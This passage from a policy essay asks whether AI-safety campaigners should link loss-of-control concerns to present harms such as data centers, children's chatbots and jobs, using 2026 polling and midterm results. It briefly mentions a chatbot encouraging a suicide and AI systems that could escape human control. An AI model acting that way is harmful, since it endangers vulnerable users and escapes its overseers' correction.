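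Restricting data centers fits those complaints. It might also slow AI down, because training and running the most capable systems takes huge numbers of chips. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning to investors that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American capacity. But companies can build elsewhere, and turning away a data center doesn't make any company test its AI systems. If the bans reduce the risk of losing control of AI, that will mostly be a side effect.

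The best reply to the objection comes from a wording experiment by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. In June, it asked likely voters about a data center in their area. When the only alternative to a ban was a data center with no rules on its AI, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data center with rules on its AI, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose the data center. So about a fifth of voters seem willing to give up a ban on a local data center if its AI is regulated.

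The rules on offer included safety requirements, protections against extreme risks, and worker retraining. The institute therefore tested a combined message, and the result can't show which part won people over. It does suggest that people's first choice of remedy is less fixed than the objection implies, and that some may ask for a ban because nobody has offered them anything else.

### What voters already support

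Some measures that bear on loss of control are very popular. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 percent were opposed. In an undated Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release.

The AI Policy Institute made voters choose between policies, which is harder than agreeing with one.

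| Option with more support | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Standards led by government | Standards led by companies | 62% to 24% |

The first result overstates support for the institute's cause, because few people would choose an option that leaves all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The choice between required and voluntary review is a better guide to support, since federal proposals differ on it. Among voters under 35, only half preferred required review. The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels, so they may differ from other voters in ways that weighting can't correct.

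Its questions about control used the easier format. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86 percent wanted an off switch. The off-switch question left out how the switch would work and what it would cost.

Chip controls attract a different group of supporters. Seventy-two percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats favored limits on exports of AI hardware and software to adversaries, the widest party gap in the survey. People who fear China evidently can support these limits without also fearing rogue AI.

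Support for a pause ranges from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds of the public, depending heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. The institute's proposed ban would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. Only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory standards, but it beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove safety. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in October 2026 over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

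We found no 2026 polls on age limits, labeling or incident reporting, so we can't compare public support for these measures with support for those more closely tied to loss of control.

None of this shows that worry about present harms created the support. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83 percent of people who expected AI to affect the country very negatively said the government had done too little to regulate it, but so did 43 percent of those who expected very positive effects. The conservatives and liberals in the Engagious focus groups also supported its proposals whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

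If 86 percent already support independent standards, a leaflet could add at most 14 points. The support described in the second premise largely exists already, without a combined message. Campaigners have more to gain by making supporters care enough to act.

### Support without urgency

Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said at the event described by Mills that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, with 1 percent putting it first. Yet when his firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

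Other polls make the issue look far more important. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). Just before the election, only 3 percent had told NBC that data centers were the country's most important issue (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). Both results can be true, because voters can name only one issue as the most important but can call several major. Reason also argues that data centers added to anger about the cost of living, which voters ranked first. If so, some voters who were angry about their electricity bills might well have named prices instead of data centers.

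A small group can still matter in a close race. Suppose that AI decides the vote of 1 percent of the electorate, that these voters would otherwise have split evenly, and that three-quarters of them choose the candidate who promises tougher rules. That candidate's margin grows by

0.75% − 0.25% = 0.5 percentage points

With 3 percent of the electorate, it would grow by 1.5 points. Either could decide a close race but would not worry a politician with a safe seat.

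### What the midterms tested

The November 2026 elections come closer than any survey to testing whether present harms can change votes and laws. Opposition to data centers was among the campaign's most discussed subjects, along with approval of President Trump, affordability and corruption, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress.

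Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to their use of voters' anxiety about technology. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

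We can't conclude that the hard line caused these victories, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Reason notes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new subject. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a data center nearby but voted Republican anyway.

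Election results for politicians friendly to AI are just as hard to interpret. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when Newsweek published its count, 13 had records that its scorecard rated as favoring faster adoption of AI. But if most Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, the losers' records would not help explain why they lost.

Campaign spending doesn't settle the question either. Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by political committees that want more safety rules or oppose the power of AI companies, and $27.9 million by committees close to the industry. All 11 candidates targeted by two of the committees critical of AI companies lost, but this was in a landslide, when candidates lose for many reasons.

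The evidence best fits Hashim's conclusion that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. Mamo's account of voters in Texas and Michigan may explain why. He said they were angry that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than about one particular thing AI had done. They seem to share a feeling about many changes, and a candidate can appeal to that feeling without mentioning a safety measure.

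### From votes to laws

The issue of AI can affect legislation even if it changed few votes, because politicians act on what they think voters want. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, interprets the election result as support for guardrails and says her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She has an interest in that interpretation because she had already sponsored an AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte.

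Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He reasons that Democrats will have less need to compromise and that legislators will be less afraid of the industry's money.

On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. If he vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, but says nothing about him is certain.

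Others are more cautious. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects AI rules to keep differing between states, though a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. The Information says it is unclear what lawmakers will do. The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Public anger about present harms has helped put AI on the agenda of a Congress that could require testing, but no such law has passed.

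### Would voters stop at the visible harms?

The new majority may prefer laws whose effects voters notice. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI policies passed in the next two years must change how voters feel in daily life for Democrats to keep their support. Parents will notice an age check on a chatbot and customers will notice a lower electricity bill, but hardly anyone will notice that an AI agent was never released because it failed a test.

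The objection about satisfied demand is most worrying here, because a law on children's chatbots could be a partial remedy like the nuclear test ban. At the Newsweek event, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of "starting with kids" but wanted to "go big", because time would move quickly. He called for product-liability rules and a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release.

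One reply is that a modest first law can create an office, staff and reporting duties that later laws extend, as Europe's rules on GM crops came to include monitoring after sale. Another is that some of the visible harms will be hard to fix. If even the people advising candidates have no answer to job losses, Congress is unlikely to satisfy voters on that subject soon.

The risk of winning support for the wrong measures therefore depends on which harm campaigners choose. If they choose harm to children, legislators could pass an age limit in a few months and treat the problem as solved. Fear for jobs will probably last longer, but it may lead people to demand training and income, which have nothing to do with controlling AI. Campaigners can reduce the risk somewhat by asking for testing in the same bill as the age limit, because legislators who want credit for protecting children would then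 have to vote on both.

### Exaggeration and trust

Combining dangers also gives a campaign more ways to be wrong. Suppose a leaflet says that AI will take half of all office jobs within two years and that AI systems could escape human control. If the jobs are still there two years later, readers have some reason to doubt the warning about losing control too.

The experiments give limited support to this objection. Readers of Roniger's fearful article found it less credible than the others, and about a quarter of people in the Politico poll thought warnings from AI leaders were marketing. But neither study followed people long enough to see whether a failed prediction made them ignore a later warning.

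In the histories of nuclear power and GM food, most of the loss of trust came from false reassurance. British officials lost credibility by calling beef safe, and the US Department of Energy lost it by hiding leaks. The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 turned out to have overestimated the danger of their early experiments, yet Europeans' trust in scientists was rising by 2005. The biologists may have helped by saying they were uncertain and then relaxing their rules as evidence came in. Campaigners can also admit uncertainty by giving no date for job losses and saying which claims experts dispute.

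Trust in government matters as well as trust in campaigners. Sixty-three percent of registered voters lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Someone can want independent standards and still expect the government to handle them badly. More frightening examples won't reduce that doubt, and might deepen it by making the problem look too big for any agency. Describing who would do the testing, and what happens when a system fails, is more likely to help.

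### Which present harms divide the parties

Liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, which partly supports the partisanship objection. The parties are closer on policy. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 survey of likely voters whose published results name no sponsor, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for an off switch differed by only five points between the parties.

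The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, while the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The researchers suggest that AI may be too new for the parties to have fixed positions. The survey took place in February and March, before the election campaign had given people more reason to take sides.

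Some present harms are much more partisan than others. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed about both human control and protecting workers, but disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Newsweek found a similar difference among members of Congress, whom it scored from 1 for skeptics of AI to 5 for boosters. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

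Ordinary voters were less divided over data centers than their representatives were. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted in the local ballots. But the issue may be starting to favor Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that the campaign group Climate Power found Democrats 21 points ahead on data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power opposes the Republicans' energy policies, so it has reason to publicize such a lead.

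An environmental message worked best in the British trial, but an American campaigner who copied it could tie AI safety to an issue that already divides the parties. Linking AI safety to jobs looks safer. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, treats the left-wing senator and Trump's former strategist as a sign that opposition to AI crosses party lines. An alliance that broad could make it less politically risky for Republican legislators to vote for a testing law, though the alliance might not hold once the two sides have to agree on what the law requires.

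### Is it honest to lead with the lesser worry?

A campaigner who is deeply worried about extinction may open a leaflet with the harm chatbots do to children because that gets more signatures. Some people who worry about catastrophe find this dishonest, and some who have campaigned on present harms for years don't like others using those harms to promote a different cause.

The best argument for merging is that people often support the same law for different reasons. A dentist who is mainly worried about mouth cancer may tell a teenager that smoking stains teeth. The stains are real, the teenager cares about them, and giving up cigarettes helps prevent both the stains and the cancer. Likewise, a union may want independent testing because of careless automation, a parent because of chatbots, and a researcher because of rogue agents. They don't have to agree, or pretend to agree, on which danger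 is worst. The dangers may also have a common cause. A company that can't stop its chatbot from encouraging a suicide has shown that it can't reliably make its systems behave as it intends.

The best argument against this is that campaigners' motives affect what they do after the leaflet has won support. Suppose the bill reaches a committee, and opponents offer to keep the tests for rogue agents if supporters drop the tests for harm to children. A campaigner who cares mostly about extinction would be tempted to accept. The parent who signed the petition would have refused, but didn't know to ask about the campaigner's priorities. Protest leaders of the 1950s who privately saw fallout as a pretext for another cause put their supporters in a similar position.

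The dentist's advice is honest because giving up cigarettes does prevent the stains. It would not be honest in the same way for a campaigner to open a leaflet with harm to children and then ask for chip controls, since chip exports have almost nothing to do with what a chatbot says to a child. The campaigner could honestly ask for independent tests covering both harm to children and loss of human control, provided that they explained the second purpose and were prepared to defend the children's part of the bill. The leaflet could include the sentence "We also want these tests because we think more powerful systems could escape human control." This might lose some signatures, but the people who signed would know what they were supporting.
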